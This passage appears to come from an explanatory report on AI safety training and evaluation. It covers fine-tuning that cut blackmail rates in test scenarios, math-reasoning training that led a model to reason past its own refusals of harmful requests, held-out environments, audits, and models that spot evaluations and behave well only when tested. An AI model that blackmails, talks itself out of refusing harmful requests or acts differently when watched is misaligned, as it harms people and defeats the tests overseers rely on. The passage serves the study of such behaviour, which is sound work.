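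Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts, but give no separate figures for it. The content of the examples seems to have mattered more than the training method. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, reducing the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment. Such improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave.

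Training can generalize in unwanted ways. When Ren and colleagues trained models on long mathematical reasoning, the models became more likely to comply with harmful requests. One model often reasoned its way to complying, for example by concluding that the request was educational. Signs of this appeared in 67.3 percent of its responses, compared with 6.3 percent before training and 31.0 percent after training on the same solutions without the reasoning. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including its own refusal.

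### Held-out environments and audits

To measure how well safety training generalizes, developers need to test the model in situations left out of training. One way is to use a held-out environment, which is a whole type of situation reserved for testing. For example, an agent might train in WebShop and be tested in ALFWorld. Another way is an audit, in which testers search widely for bad behaviour instead of repeating one scenario. Automated audits typically use one language model to create situations and another to judge the responses.

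Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of blackmail scenarios and 5 percent of other risky situations, and blackmail scenarios make up 1 percent of all risky situations. Its overall rate of misbehavior is 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.15 percent. If training reduces the blackmail rate to 1 percent and changes nothing else, misbehavior on the blackmail test falls twentyfold, but the overall rate only falls to 4.96 percent. The developers also lose a useful warning sign, because the blackmail test no longer reflects the model's general tendencies.

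An audit can lose its value in the same way. If developers try fifty training methods and keep the one with the best audit score, they have fitted their choice to the audit, even though the model never trained on it. A small audit can also miss rare misbehaviour, just as a small number of attempts can miss a rare correct answer.

Tests of any size can mislead if the model recognizes them. Barzdukas and colleagues note that frontier models can often distinguish artificial evaluations from real use. A model that behaved well only when it recognized a test would be like Alice, with the test as label A. Its scores on the audits it recognized would not predict its behaviour in use.
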